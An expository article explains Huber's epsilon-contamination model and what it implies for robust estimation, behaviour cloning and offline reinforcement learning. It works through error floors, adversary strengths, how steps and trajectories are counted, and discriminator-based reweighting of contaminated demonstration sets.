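# The epsilon-contamination model in robust imitation and offline learning: what it assumes and how the corruption rate bounds performance

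## The contamination model and the learning problems it is applied to

The epsilon-contamination model describes a dataset in which most entries come from the source one wants to learn about, but a limited share, ε (epsilon), may be anything. The statistician Peter Huber introduced it in 1964 to study how a few gross errors affect an estimate such as an average. Machine learning researchers later applied it to imitation learning, in which a program learns a task from recordings of an expert doing it, and to offline reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from a fixed log of past decisions and their results. They want to know how far the learned behaviour can fall short of the best behaviour, or of the expert's, when a share ε of the data is bad.

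In Huber's formulation each data point is an independent draw from the mixture

(1 − ε)P + εQ,

where P is the clean distribution and Q is an arbitrary one. Bateni and Dalalyan (2019), in *Confidence regions and minimax rates in outlier-robust estimation on the probability simplex*, describe the mechanism as a separate decision for every observation: with probability 1 − ε it comes from P, otherwise from Q. One of their examples is an election poll. Most participants name the candidate they intend to vote for, some prefer to hide their opinion, and the pollster receives a single pile of answers with nothing to tell the two groups apart. The share ε is the contamination rate. Statisticians call the points from P inliers and the points from Q outliers, though an outlier in this sense need not look unusual.

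The formula assumes less than most statistical models do, but it requires the clean source P to be the same for every data point and reasonably well behaved. As the textbook chapter *Introduction to Robust Statistics* explains, without assumptions about the clean data, one cannot tell a corrupted entry from a genuine one that lies far from the rest. Results about contaminated data therefore nearly always require a condition on P, for instance that it is a normal distribution or has bounded variance.

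For most purposes, the contamination rate has an upper limit below one half. At ε = 1/2, half the data come from P and half from Q, and if Q is also a plausible clean source, nobody can tell which half is the contamination.

The model assumes nothing about Q. *Introduction to Robust Statistics* contrasts this with two more optimistic views of error. If corruption follows a known random process, it can often be cancelled out, and if every entry is off by only a little, a numerically stable method may be enough. The contamination model is meant for the remaining case, where a few entries are wrong in ways that nobody predicted. It is a poor fit for a dataset in which every entry is slightly wrong, because ε is then 1. The learner also isn't told which points are bad. Some methods get around this by adding a clean reference set, a small number of examples known to be sound, which is not part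 of the model.

Q can have innocent causes. *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* (2024) lists errors by a data curator and a slightly wrong statistical model alongside deliberate data poisoning, and the same mathematics applies to all three. The drawback of this generality is that, at a constant ε, some error remains however much data one collects (the error floor). For this reason, *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of the field, calls Huber's model "quite pessimistic".

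### Versions of the model

Papers use the term ε-contamination for the mixture above and for other models. These models differ in how many points are bad, what may happen to the good ones, and what information the corruption can depend on. Most papers assume an adversary, an imagined opponent who picks the worst corruption the model allows. A guarantee against this adversary also covers corruption from clerical errors and broken sensors.

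Under Huber's mixture the number of bad points is random. With 1,000 points and ε = 0.05, it averages 50, with a standard deviation of about 7. Many later papers fix the number instead, and Liu and Neykov (2025), in *Robust density estimation over star-shaped density classes*, name this as a key difference between their setting and Huber's. The difference seldom matters much in practice. Bateni and Dalalyan prove that an estimator's worst-case expected error with a random count at rate ε is at most its worst-case error with a fixed count at rate 2ε, plus a term for the case where far more points are bad than expected. That term includes the factor e^(−nε/3), where n is the number of points. In the example above, this factor is about 6 in 100 million.

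If the unknown quantity can take any value, even a tiny chance that the bad points outnumber the good ones makes the expected error infinite. This is one reason guarantees in this field usually hold with high probability rather than on average.

Huber's mixture also only adds bad points, which dilute the clean data but never remove any particular part of them. Suppose that 3% of voters support a small party. At ε = 0.05, their honest answers still make up at least 0.95 × 3% = 2.85% of the poll. An adversary who can delete answers as well as insert them could remove the party from the data. *Introduction to Robust Statistics* calls this general contamination. The adversary replaces a share ε of the clean distribution with something else. The result can be any distribution within total variation distance ε of P, which means that no event's probability changes by more than ε. Every Huber mixture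 meets that condition, but not every distribution that meets it is a Huber mixture, so contamination in total variation is strictly stronger, as Diakonikolas and Kane (2019) point out in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*.

The remaining difference is whether the adversary sees the data. *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* (Canonne, Hopkins and colleagues, 2023) compares the definitions. An oblivious adversary knows P and the learner's algorithm but must choose the bad points before the clean sample is drawn. These points may depend on one another, unlike those in Huber's mixture. In strong contamination, the adversary inspects all n points of the clean sample, then replaces any εn of them with whatever will do the most harm. A few models lie in between, such as "malicious noise", in which data arrive one at a time and the adversary has seen the past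 points but not the future ones.

The contamination models, from weakest to strongest, are Huber's mixture, its fixed-count counterpart, oblivious contamination, and strong contamination. An algorithm that withstands strong contamination also withstands the weaker forms at roughly the same ε. A proof that no algorithm can succeed is most informative when it already holds for Huber's mixture.

Blanc and Valiant (2024) prove in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* that, for a very wide range of corruptions, an adversary gains little in principle from seeing the data. Any algorithm that copes with a blind adversary, who can't see the data, can be made to cope with a seeing one by collecting a larger dataset and running the algorithm on a random part of it. This works because, once the learner uses only a random part of the data, a randomised blind adversary can always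 imitate a seeing one closely. They illustrate this with fair coin flips, of which the adversary may alter half. An adversary who sees the flips can make them all heads or all tails, whichever takes fewer changes. No single biased coin chosen in advance produces that pattern, but a blind adversary can produce it exactly by picking at random between a two-headed and a two-tailed coin.

The main weakness is that their general bound requires a dataset whose size grows with the fourth power of the original. That is impractical for anyone who has to record demonstrations by hand. For some tasks, an adversary that sees the data is also more harmful than one that doesn't. Canonne and colleagues studied a test of whether the mean of a high-dimensional Gaussian is zero or at least some distance away. For a range of small ε and small distances, the test needs strictly more data against an adversary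 that sees the data. The two adversaries are equally harmful when the task is to estimate the mean. Canonne and colleagues also give evidence that the difference in the testing problem disappears for algorithms that run in reasonable time. Keeping a training set secret from a would-be poisoner therefore probably protects it less than one might expect.

The name "ε-contamination" can refer to different models. *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) cites Huber when introducing the term, but its definition lets the adversary inspect the clean data and replace any ε fraction of it, which is strong contamination. In robust control, *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty* (2021) and *Statistical Convergence of Transformer Encoder-Accelerated Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) use the mixture to describe a set of transition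 rules that a policy might meet at deployment, not bad entries in the training data.

### Learning from recorded behaviour

The running example is a robot that delivers parcels in an office building. At each step the robot is in some state, which includes its position, whether it is carrying a parcel and whether the door ahead is open. It then takes an action, such as moving forward, turning or waiting. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. A trajectory is the recorded sequence of states and actions from one complete run, and the horizon, H, is the number of steps in that run. A delivery takes 100 steps, so H = 100.

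Suppose an experienced operator steers the robot through several hundred deliveries and records them. The simplest way to learn from the recordings is behaviour cloning, which treats imitation as supervised learning. It picks the policy, out of those under consideration, that makes the recorded actions most likely. Formally, it minimises the average of −log π(a | s) over all recorded pairs of a state s and an action a, where π(a | s) is the probability that the policy π gives to action a in state s.

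The logarithm makes this procedure sensitive to bad data. If a policy gives the operator's action a probability of 0.99, the pair adds about 0.01 to the sum. A false pair whose action has a probability of 0.0001 under the same policy adds about 9.2, as much as roughly 900 good pairs. Fitting can reduce that term only by moving the policy towards the false action. In *Robust Imitation Learning from Corrupted Demonstrations*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2022) attribute this sensitivity to the use of an average, which a few extreme terms can shift by almost any amount.

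Offline reinforcement learning, unlike behaviour cloning, needs information about how well a delivery went. Its data are logged transitions, each of which holds a state, the action taken, the reward received and the next state. The reward might be 1 when a parcel reaches its desk and 0 otherwise. The learner looks for a policy with a high expected total reward, and because it can use the rewards to tell which actions worked, it can in principle do better than whoever produced the log. "Offline" means that the learner has only the log, so the robot cannot try a corridor to see what happens.

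In both settings, suboptimality measures failure. It is the expected total reward of a comparison policy minus that of the learned policy when both run in the clean environment. The comparison policy is the expert in imitation learning and usually the best possible policy in offline reinforcement learning. If the operator delivers 95 parcels in 100 attempts and the learned policy delivers 80, the suboptimality is 0.15 parcels per run.

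The papers scale rewards differently, which affects how their bounds compare. Zhang and colleagues allow an average reward of up to 1 per step, so the total for a run can reach H. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) caps the total at a number R that need not grow with H; R is 1 for a task that simply succeeds or fails. Liu and colleagues have no fixed horizon. They weight a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, for some γ below 1, and 1/(1 − γ) serves as the horizon, which is again 100 steps when γ = 0.99.

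How much a learner can learn from a log also depends on the log's coverage, meaning how well it represents the situations that a good policy would meet. If the operator always took the stairs, the log has no data on the lift, and more recordings of the stairs will not change that. Zhang and colleagues describe each pair of state and action by a list of features and measure coverage by how much the logged features vary in the direction in which they vary least (the smallest eigenvalue of the features' second-moment matrix). When there are finitely many pairs and each has its own feature, this number is the share of the log that falls on the rarest pair. Full coverage in this sense is a strong requirement, since it extends even to corridors that no sensible delivery would use. Zhang and colleagues therefore also study partial coverage, in which the log has to represent only the situations that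 the comparison policy meets.

### What ε counts

A contamination rate can be interpreted only if the unit being counted is known. Liu and colleagues count individual state-action pairs, while Zhang and colleagues count logged transitions. *Rethinking Demonstration Unlearning in Imitation Learning for Robotics* (2026) counts whole demonstrations. In its dataset, 30 of 130 recordings demonstrate carrying an object to the wrong release point, so ε is 23%. The steps in those 30 recordings are consistent with one another, and together they demonstrate the wrong task coherently. A dataset with scattered errors in 23% of its steps would have the same contamination rate but be very different.

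If each of the delivery robot's steps is corrupted independently with probability 1%, a 100-step trajectory has no corrupted steps with probability 0.99^100, or about 37%, so about 63% of trajectories contain at least one. In general, a per-step rate of ε gives a rate of 1 − (1 − ε)^H for trajectories of H steps. This is roughly Hε when Hε is small, and it approaches 1 as Hε grows.

| Share of steps altered | H = 10 | H = 100 | H = 1,000 |
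|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% of trajectories | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 40% | 99.4% | practically all |

In 100-step runs, most trajectories are altered once the per-step corruption rate passes about 0.7%. A guarantee that requires mostly clean trajectories no longer holds at that point, even though more than 99% of individual steps are correct.

Statisticians see the same effect in ordinary data tables, where each row is a case and each cell is one measurement. *Challenges of cellwise outliers* (2023) gives the example of a table with 15 columns. If 5% of the cells are bad, more than half of the rows contain at least one bad cell on average. According to *Cellwise Outliers* (2026), methods designed to handle bad rows need at least half of the rows to be entirely clean, so they are no longer reliable for such a table.

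The 63% figure assumes that errors fall independently. If the altered steps instead fill whole runs, then altering 1% of steps affects 1% of trajectories at any horizon. *High-dimensional robust precision matrix estimation* (2015) makes the corresponding point about tables: when contamination hits all the cells of a row together, the clean share of rows stays at 1 − ε however many columns there are. An adversary who can alter 1% of the steps in a dataset of 100-step runs can affect every trajectory by altering one step in each. For runs of equal length, the share of trajectories affected can range from ε to Hε (or 100%, if Hε is larger than that), and independent errors give a share between these limits.

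An algorithm can multiply the corruption rate in a similar way. The method in *Sparse Offline Reinforcement Learning with Corruption Robustness* (2025) divides its N logged transitions into H equal parts, one for each step of the run. Because ε is an average over the whole dataset, the rate in a single part can be much higher. In the worst case, all the bad transitions fall in the same part and make up a share Hε of it. With H = 100, an overall rate of 0.1% then becomes 10% in that part.

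The better unit for counting corruption, steps or trajectories, depends on how the errors arise. Counting steps gives a smaller corruption rate. If one entry in a trajectory of 100 is false, the other 99 are still good, but an analysis that counts trajectories lets the adversary rewrite all 100. However, Huber's model assumes independent data points, and the steps of a run are not independent, because the robot's position depends on where it was a moment earlier. Separate deliveries come much closer to independent draws. Liu and colleagues acknowledge the dependence between steps and replace the usual argument for independent samples with one that allows for dependence over time.

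### Corrupted records and corrupted runs

Liu and colleagues mention that an expert can make a mistake in a hard situation during a demonstration, and that the person or system recording a successful run can corrupt the data afterwards, by accident or on purpose.

In recorded corruption, the log contains an action that the robot did not take. For example, an operator correctly turns a delivery robot left at a junction, but the log records a right turn. The robot still goes on to deliver the parcel, so every later state in the log belongs to a proper delivery and only the one entry is false. In executed corruption, the robot actually takes the wrong action. If the operator's hand slips and the robot turns right, the log is accurate, but the robot is now in the wrong corridor, and the remaining steps show it recovering or failing to recover.

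*Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations* (2025) produces noisy demonstrations of the video game BeamRider in the second way. With a set probability, between 1% and 50% in different trials, the game executes a random action instead of the one the player's policy chose. Sriraman and colleagues build a theory on the same idea, in which the expert follows the correct policy at each step with probability 1 − η and otherwise draws an action from a noise distribution. This per-action noise rate η (eta) differs from ε, the share of a finished dataset that is bad.

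Recorded and executed corruption can produce the same number of wrong actions but very different data. Suppose again that each step has a 1% chance of corruption, independent of the other steps. With recorded corruption, about 1% of the entries at step 50 are false, but the robot is where it should be in every run. With executed corruption, about 1% of the actions at step 50 are also wrong, but by then about 40% of the runs have already had at least one wrong action. In many of those runs, the robot may be somewhere a competent operator would never take it.

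Executed noise can also be described in Huber's terms. A run has probability (1 − η)^H of containing no noisy action, and such runs follow exactly the clean expert's distribution. The noisy expert's trajectories are therefore a Huber mixture, with the trajectory as the unit and ε = 1 − (1 − η)^H. For η = 0.01 and H = 100, ε is about 63%, above the limit of one half, where an arbitrary Q would make learning hopeless. Sriraman and colleagues still prove that learning is possible because they assume more about the noise than Huber did. In their main offline analysis, the learner knows both η and the noise distribution, but the number of trajectories it needs can still grow exponentially with H.

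Whether an executed slip counts as corruption depends on what the learner does with the data. For behaviour cloning it does, because the method copies every logged action, including mistakes. For offline reinforcement learning, an accurately logged wrong turn is a valid transition because it records what happens when the robot turns right at that junction, including the missing reward. It may also improve the log's coverage. A falsified entry harms both kinds of learner. If a left turn is logged as "right", the cloned policy learns the wrong action, and the reinforcement learner learns the wrong outcome for a right turn.

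## Estimating an average from contaminated data

In 1964, Huber studied how to estimate a single quantity from repeated measurements, a problem with no states, actions or rewards. Most of the measurements follow a normal distribution with a known spread, centered on the true value, and a share ε of all measurements are gross errors.

Suppose the true value is 0, the standard deviation is 1, and a fault in the instrument turns 5% of the readings into 100. The average of a large sample is then about 0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × 100 = 5. If the faulty value were a million, the average would be 50,000. The median, which has half the readings on either side, barely moves. All the faulty readings lie above it, so the half of the sample below it is entirely clean. It therefore sits at the point b where

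0.95 × Φ(b) = 0.5.

Here Φ(b) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below b. This gives Φ(b) ≈ 0.526 and b ≈ 0.066, whether the faulty readings equal 100 or a million. For a general ε, the shift is Φ⁻¹(1/(2(1 − ε))), or roughly 1.25ε when ε is small. No other contamination at the same rate moves the median further (Loh, 2023, *Robust statistics*, lecture slides).

On clean normal data, the median's variance is about 57% higher than the mean's. Huber was mainly interested in this variation from one sample to the next, and he proposed a compromise between the two estimators. The mean minimises the sum of squared distances to the readings, and the median minimises the sum of absolute distances. Huber's estimator uses a penalty that grows with the square of the distance up to a cutoff k and linearly beyond it. When the contamination is symmetric around the true value, the right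 k gives the smallest worst-case variance among estimators of this general type. At ε = 5%, that k is about 1.4, and the variance on clean data is about 5% above the mean's. If all the bad readings are at 100, however, Huber's estimate shifts by about 0.088, somewhat more than the median does.

### The error that no estimator can avoid

Loh warns against relying on the removal of obvious outliers, such as a group of 100s among readings close to 0. Several outliers can mask one another, and identifying which readings are unusual already requires a fairly robust estimate. A deeper problem is that the most harmful readings don't look unusual at all.

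Suppose the true value is either −0.066 or +0.066, and let p₁ and p₂ be the densities of clean readings in the two cases. An adversary with 5% of the data can produce the same observed density in both:

f(x) = 0.95 × max(p₁(x), p₂(x)).

If the true value is −0.066, the clean readings contribute 0.95p₁, and the adversary adds false readings wherever p₂ is higher than p₁, until the total reaches f. If the true value is +0.066, the clean readings contribute 0.95p₂, and the adversary adds false readings wherever p₁ is higher, until the total again reaches f.

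The gap has to fit within the adversary's share of the data. Its size is (1 − ε) times the area by which one density exceeds the other, and that area is the total variation distance between them. The disguise therefore works whenever

total variation distance ≤ ε/(1 − ε).

If the distance is below this limit, the adversary has more false readings than it needs and can put the extras in the same place in both cases. At ε = 5% the limit is about 0.053. Two normal distributions with unit variance and means Δ apart have a total variation distance of 2Φ(Δ/2) − 1, which reaches the limit at Δ/2 ≈ 0.066.

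Any estimator applied to data from f gives the same estimate in both cases, so in one of them it is wrong by at least 0.066, however large the sample. This error floor equals the median's worst-case shift, since solving 2Φ(Δ/2) − 1 = ε/(1 − ε) gives Φ(Δ/2) = 1/(2(1 − ε)), the same equation as before. With unlimited data, no estimator has a better worst case than the median. An adversary who can also delete clean readings can nearly double the floor, to about 0.126.

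When the true value is −0.066, the false readings in this construction all lie above 0 and only about 1% of them exceed 3, so no rule for discarding extreme values would catch them. The floor is therefore a worst case, and a careful analyst can do much better when the false readings are all 100.

### When more data stops helping

Chen, Gao and Ren (2017), in *Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model*, turn this argument into a bound for any statistical model. Let P_θ be the clean distribution when the unknown quantity is θ, and let L(θ₁, θ₂) be the loss from answering θ₁ when the truth is θ₂. They define the modulus of continuity as

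ω(ε) = the largest L(θ₁, θ₂) over all pairs with TV(P_θ₁, P_θ₂) ≤ ε/(1 − ε),

where TV is the total variation distance. In words, ω(ε) is the largest difference that contamination can hide. If M(0) is the best achievable worst-case loss on clean data, then under contamination the worst-case loss of every estimator is at least of the order of

max(M(0), ω(ε)).

"Of the order of" means up to a constant factor that doesn't depend on the sample size or on ε.

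This lower bound doesn't show that any estimator attains it. *A General Decision Theory for Huber's ε-Contamination Model* (Chen, Gao and Ren, 2015) gives an estimator that does, for a broad range of models, when the loss is the total variation distance. The method, which doesn't require knowing ε, runs a tournament between candidate distributions. For each pair, it finds the event whose probability differs most between the two candidates, then picks the candidate whose predicted probability is closer to the observed frequency. With n readings, each bad one can change that frequency by at most 1/n, so a share ε of bad readings can change it by at most ε.

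For the mean of a normal distribution with unit variance, the squared error is on the order of max(1/n, ε²). The two terms are equal at n = 1/ε², which is 400 readings at ε = 5% and 10,000 at ε = 1%. The table gives the root-mean-square error for the running example, calculated from the large-sample formula for the median.

| Readings | Mean, clean data | Median, 5% of readings at 100 |
|---|---|---|
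| 100 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| 400 | 0.05 | 0.093 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.067 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.066 |

Going from 10,000 readings to a million reduces the median's error by about 2%, while halving the contamination rate would roughly halve the error. Once contamination adds more error than random sampling does, checking data is a better use of effort than collecting more.

By the same formula, the error stays of the same order as on clean data as long as at most about √n of the n readings are bad. As the dataset grows, this limit rises in number but falls as a share of the data, from about 100 bad readings in 10,000 (1%) to about 1,000 in a million (0.1%).

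The floor's dependence on ε varies with the assumptions about the clean data. Diakonikolas and Kane give a floor of order ε for normal data, and of order √ε if the variance is only known to be at most 1. In the second case, the clean distribution may include a rare, distant group. A group that makes up 5% of the data and lies about 4.5 away contributes roughly 1 to the variance and 0.22 to the mean. An adversary can delete such a group or add a fake one, and nobody can tell which has happened. *Density Estimation with Contaminated Data* (Liu and Gao, 2018) gives a floor of order ε^(β/(β+1)) for estimating the height of a density curve at one point, where β measures how smooth the curve is. At the same ε, the floor is therefore higher for rougher curves.

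Contamination is easier to handle when the data are bounded. In an election poll, if 5% of the answers are false, they can move a candidate's share by at most five percentage points. Bateni and Dalalyan prove that the ordinary average attains the best possible rate for data of this kind. The median's advantage over the mean comes entirely from readings that can be arbitrarily far from the rest.

### Contamination near one half

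At ε = 1/2 the limit ε/(1 − ε) equals 1, and no two distributions are further apart than that in total variation. The adversary can therefore disguise any true value as any other, and the floor becomes infinite. For normal readings with unit variance, it rises slowly at first:

| ε | 1% | 5% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 49% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error floor | 0.013 | 0.066 | 0.14 | 0.32 | 0.57 | 0.97 | 2.06 |

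Even when 49% of the data is contaminated, the unavoidable error in estimating a normal mean is only about two standard deviations. Normal distributions have thin tails, so two of them hardly overlap once their means are a few standard deviations apart, and the adversary needs almost half the data to hide a larger gap. *Optimal estimation of the null distribution in large-scale inference* (2024) gives the order of the median's error as √log(1/(1 − 2ε)) when ε is close to 1/2, which grows without bound but very slowly as ε approaches 1/2.

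Random error grows much faster as ε approaches 50%. *Minimax Rates for Robust Gaussian Mean Estimation Near the Breakdown Point* (Peng and Neykov, 2026) shows that if an adversary sees N readings and replaces a share ε of them, the data are no more informative than N(1 − 2ε) clean readings, up to a constant factor. With 10,000 readings and ε = 49%, N(1 − 2ε) is 200. Roughly speaking, the adversary makes the false readings look like draws from a distribution with a different, equally plausible mean, so each one cancels a genuine reading.

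When the contamination rate exceeds one half, learning is possible only with a weaker goal or extra information. Peng and Neykov mention list-decodable learning, in which the algorithm returns a short list of candidate answers, at least one of which is close to the truth. A clean reference set could then help choose from the list.

### Readings with many coordinates

In most machine learning datasets, each reading is a long list of numbers. Suppose each reading has d coordinates with independent normal noise of unit variance, and error is the Euclidean distance between the estimated and true means. With n clean readings, the average has an error of about √(d/n).

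The median can be extended to d dimensions by taking it separately in each coordinate, but an adversary can then shift every coordinate by 0.066 at once, for a total error of 0.066√d. With 10,000 coordinates and a true mean of zero, an adversary who places 5% of the readings at (1, 1, …, 1) moves this estimate by 6.6 and the plain average by only 5.

The error floor does not have to grow with the dimension d. In 1975 the statistician John Tukey proposed a median that takes every direction into account, not just the coordinate axes. The depth of a point is the smallest share of the data on one side of any flat cut through it, and Tukey's median is the deepest point. Chen and colleagues prove that its error is of the order of √(d/n) + ε, and that no estimator has a better rate. The ε term does not depend on d, although their proof needs ε to be below about one third. With logged decision data,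 however, the unavoidable loss does grow with the number of features.

Such an estimate was hard to compute. Tukey's median is NP-hard to compute in general, so no known algorithm computes it in reasonable time when the dimension d is large. Diakonikolas and Kane describe an alternative with the same accuracy, but it must examine a number of directions that grows exponentially with d. Until 2016, every known fast algorithm had an error that grew with d.

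Discarding distant points doesn't solve the problem either. In 10,000 dimensions a clean reading typically lies about 100 away from the mean, because many small deviations add up. The false readings at (1, 1, …, 1) are also 100 away, so individually they don't stand out, but they all lie in the same direction.

A small group of false readings can move the average a long way only if they lie far out in a common direction, which also inflates the variance in that direction. *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2016) uses this to find them. Clean readings have a variance of 1 in every direction, and in this example the false readings add about 475 to the variance in the direction where they lie. The algorithm finds the direction in which the data vary most. If the variance there is close to 1, it returns the average.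 Otherwise, it removes readings that lie far out in that direction and repeats.

For a normal distribution with unknown mean and covariance, the algorithm's error in total variation distance is at most on the order of ε log^(3/2)(1/ε), regardless of d. It needs d²/ε² readings, up to logarithmic factors. *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (2017), a follow-up, reduced this from the d³/ε² required by the original analysis. When only the mean is unknown, fast algorithms now attain the full rate √(d/n) + ε under Huber's model.

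### Unknown ε and structured contamination

Estimating the mean doesn't require knowing ε, since the median has no setting that depends on it. Judging the estimate's accuracy is much harder. Nobody can estimate ε from the data when Q is arbitrary, because the false readings may look just like clean ones. An analyst who is sure that ε is at most 5% can allow for a shift of 0.066, but that margin doesn't shrink if the data are clean.

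*Adaptive Robust Confidence Intervals* (2024) shows that one can do better, though only slightly. For n clean, normally distributed readings, the shortest interval that stays valid under possible contamination shrinks in proportion to 1/√log n, instead of the usual 1/√n. Halving the usual interval takes four times as many readings, while halving this one means going from n readings to n⁴, for instance from 100 to 100 million. The shrinkage is slow because readings that look like clean data centred on 0 could also come from a true value of 0.01 with 5% contamination. An adversary can make the two cases almost identical for all readings below about 5, and clean data exceed 5 less than once in three million readings.

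Computation is also an obstacle when the data have many coordinates. *Adaptive Robust Confidence Sets in High Dimensions* (Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence that a broad class of algorithms needs about d^m time to narrow the confidence region to a width of 1/√m, where d is the number of coordinates. A fast algorithm can therefore find a near-optimal estimate without being able to certify its accuracy.

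Other recent work restricts what the false readings can look like. In mean-shift contamination, each false reading is a clean reading shifted by an arbitrary amount, so it keeps its normal noise. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Robust Mean Estimation with Mean-Shift Contamination* (2026) studies when the error can then go to zero as the data grow, which is impossible in Huber's model. This adversary can't use the disguise described earlier, because the disguise requires false readings with a variance of about 0.43 and shifted clean readings have a variance of at least 1.

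*Robust Regression with Adaptive Contamination in Response* (2026) studies regression, which predicts a response from inputs, when an adversary can falsify the responses but not the inputs. The best possible error rate in this setting is lower than under Huber's model, by an amount that depends on how often extreme inputs occur. The counterpart in imitation learning is corruption of the recorded actions but not the states.

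## Demonstration sets that contain some bad trajectories

In the simplest kind of contaminated demonstration set, each run is either clean or corrupted as a whole. Most of the delivery robot's recordings come from the experienced operator, but a share ε come from a trainee who takes wrong corridors and sometimes leaves parcels at the wrong desk. This is executed corruption, because the recordings are accurate but the trainee performs the task less well.

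Li, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Imitation Learning from Imperfection*, analysed what happens when behaviour cloning treats all such runs alike. Their model is Huber's mixture with the trajectory as the unit, the expert as the clean source and a single worse policy as the contamination. They prove that the clone's expected suboptimality is at most of the order of

ε × (V_E − V_B) + |S|H² log N / N.

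V_E and V_B are the expected total rewards of the expert and the worse policy, |S| is the number of states and N is the number of runs. The second term is sampling error, which vanishes as N grows, leaving only the first. If the expert scores 100, the worse policy scores 40 and ε is 0.2, the bad runs lower the learned policy's score by 0.2 × 60 = 12 points at any sample size.

The loss persists because the clone learns to reproduce the mixture. With enough data, its probability of taking an action in a given state at a given step equals the share of recorded runs that did so, among those that reached that state at that step. If 80% of the runs turn left at the first junction and 20% turn right, the clone turns right 20% of the time. It is then in a corridor that only the trainee's runs visit, and it copies the trainee from there on. At every step, the clone meets states and takes actions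 with the same frequencies as in the dataset. Expected total reward is a sum over those states and actions, so the clone earns

(1 − ε)V_E + εV_B = 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 40 = 88.

Li and colleagues also construct a problem in which cloning loses this much. The state never changes during a run, one action earns a reward of 1 at each step, and every other action earns nothing. The expert always takes the rewarded action and the other policy never does, so the clone errs on a fraction ε of the steps. This limit applies to cloning rather than to learning in general, since a learner that took the most common action in each state would match the expert here whenever ε is below one half.

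### Two assumptions behind the bound

This analysis allows policies to depend on the step number, which many practical policies don't take as input. Suppose that in the bad runs the robot waits at the first junction for all 100 steps, while in the good runs it leaves at once. With ε = 0.2, the dataset then has 25 waits at the junction for every departure, so a clone that doesn't use the step number has a 3.8% chance of leaving at each step. If the parcel has to leave within ten steps, the clone succeeds 32% of the time, rather than the 80% that the formula gives. If it has 100 steps, the clone succeeds 98% of the time, which is better than the mixture. A slow bad run can therefore influence the clone more than its share of the trajectories.

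The second assumption is that the demonstrator actually took the bad actions in the data. Suppose instead that 1% of the runs record the expert's states with false actions at every step. The clone then chooses a wrong action with probability 1% at each step along the expert's route. If one wrong action ruins a delivery, the clone fails in about 63% of 100-step runs. If the bad actions had been taken, the same ε would lower the clone's average reward by at most 1% of the reward range.

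Li and colleagues tested both kinds of bad trajectory. For each of four simulated walking robots, they used one expert trajectory plus extra data, and scored the results on a scale from 0% (random actions) to 100% (the expert). Cloning the expert trajectory alone scored 38% on average. When the extra data came from the training history of an agent that quickly reached expert level, cloning everything scored 92%. Imperfect data can therefore be worth including when good data is scarce.

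In the other test, the extra data consisted of ten clean expert runs and five whose recorded actions Li and colleagues had replaced with random ones. Five of the 16 runs in total were corrupted, so ε was 31%. Cloning everything scored 35%, slightly worse than cloning one good run, although the dataset held eleven. On the Walker robot it scored about 10%. A loss this large would be surprising if the robot had actually taken the random actions, because under the formula cloning would then lose only about 31% of the gap between expert and random performance, plus sampling error. False action labels on good states are a likely reason for the larger loss.

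### Reweighting with a clean reference set

Li and colleagues use the known expert runs to decide how much weight to give each state-action pair in the other recordings. *Density-Ratio Weighted Behavioral Cloning* (Pandian and Baheri, 2025) applies the same idea to poisoned datasets, but weights whole trajectories.

The method starts with a discriminator, a classifier that sees equal numbers of trajectories from the clean reference set and from the main dataset. For each trajectory τ, it estimates the probability d(τ) that τ came from the reference set. If p_clean is the distribution of clean runs and p = (1 − ε)p_clean + εp_bad is that of the main dataset, the best possible discriminator has

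d = p_clean / (p_clean + p), and therefore d/(1 − d) = p_clean / p.

This ratio serves as the weight w. The learner then fits a policy to the main dataset by minimising the weighted loss

(1/N) Σᵢ wᵢ Σₜ −log π(aₜ | sₜ),

where i runs over the trajectories and t over the steps of each one. Because w × p = p_clean, the expected weighted loss equals the loss on clean data alone.

At ε = 0.2, a run that the trainee would never produce gets a weight of 1/0.8 = 1.25. Its d is only 0.56, because the discriminator can't do much better than guess when most of the main dataset is also good. A run ten times as likely to come from the trainee as from the operator gets a weight of 0.36, and a run that the operator would never produce gets zero.

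Weighted cloning helps only if the discriminator generalises across state-action pairs. Li and colleagues prove that if the discriminator treats every pair as a separate case, weighted cloning gives the same policy as cloning the reference set. A good action missing from the reference set then gets zero weight, however often it occurs in the rest of the data.

Their positive result assumes that a linear classifier, working from some list of features, can separate the expert's actions in the expert's states from everything else. Under this and some further conditions, the ε term disappears and the suboptimality is of the order of

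|S|H² / (N_E + N_S/μ).

N_E and N_S are the numbers of expert and extra runs, and μ is the largest ratio of how often the expert meets a situation to how often the other policy does. With 10 expert runs, 1,000 extra runs and μ = 20, the data is about as useful as 60 expert runs. The assumption is strong because it nearly requires features that already encode what the expert would do. The analysis also needs a well-chosen cutoff for discarding low weights, although a cutoff of zero worked in the experiments.

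In the test with five falsified runs, weighting raised the average score from 35% to 69%, though an earlier discriminator method did better on two of the robots, Ant and Hopper. On five Atari games with falsified actions, cloning the expert data alone scored 32%, cloning all the data scored 27%, and weighted cloning scored 36%.

Weighting by resemblance to the expert can also discard useful data, as Yue, Liu and colleagues (2024) point out in *How to Leverage Diverse Demonstrations in Offline Imitation Learning*. Suppose the trainee once strayed into a storeroom and found the way back to the main corridor. The operator never entered the storeroom, so a discriminator rejects that part of the run, even though it shows how a robot lost there could get back. Yue and colleagues instead select actions by whether they lead to states that the expert visits. Their method did better than existing ones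 on 20 of 21 benchmarks.

### Does the guarantee depend on ε?

Pandian and Baheri describe their error bound as independent of the contamination rate. That holds only under conditions that themselves depend on ε.

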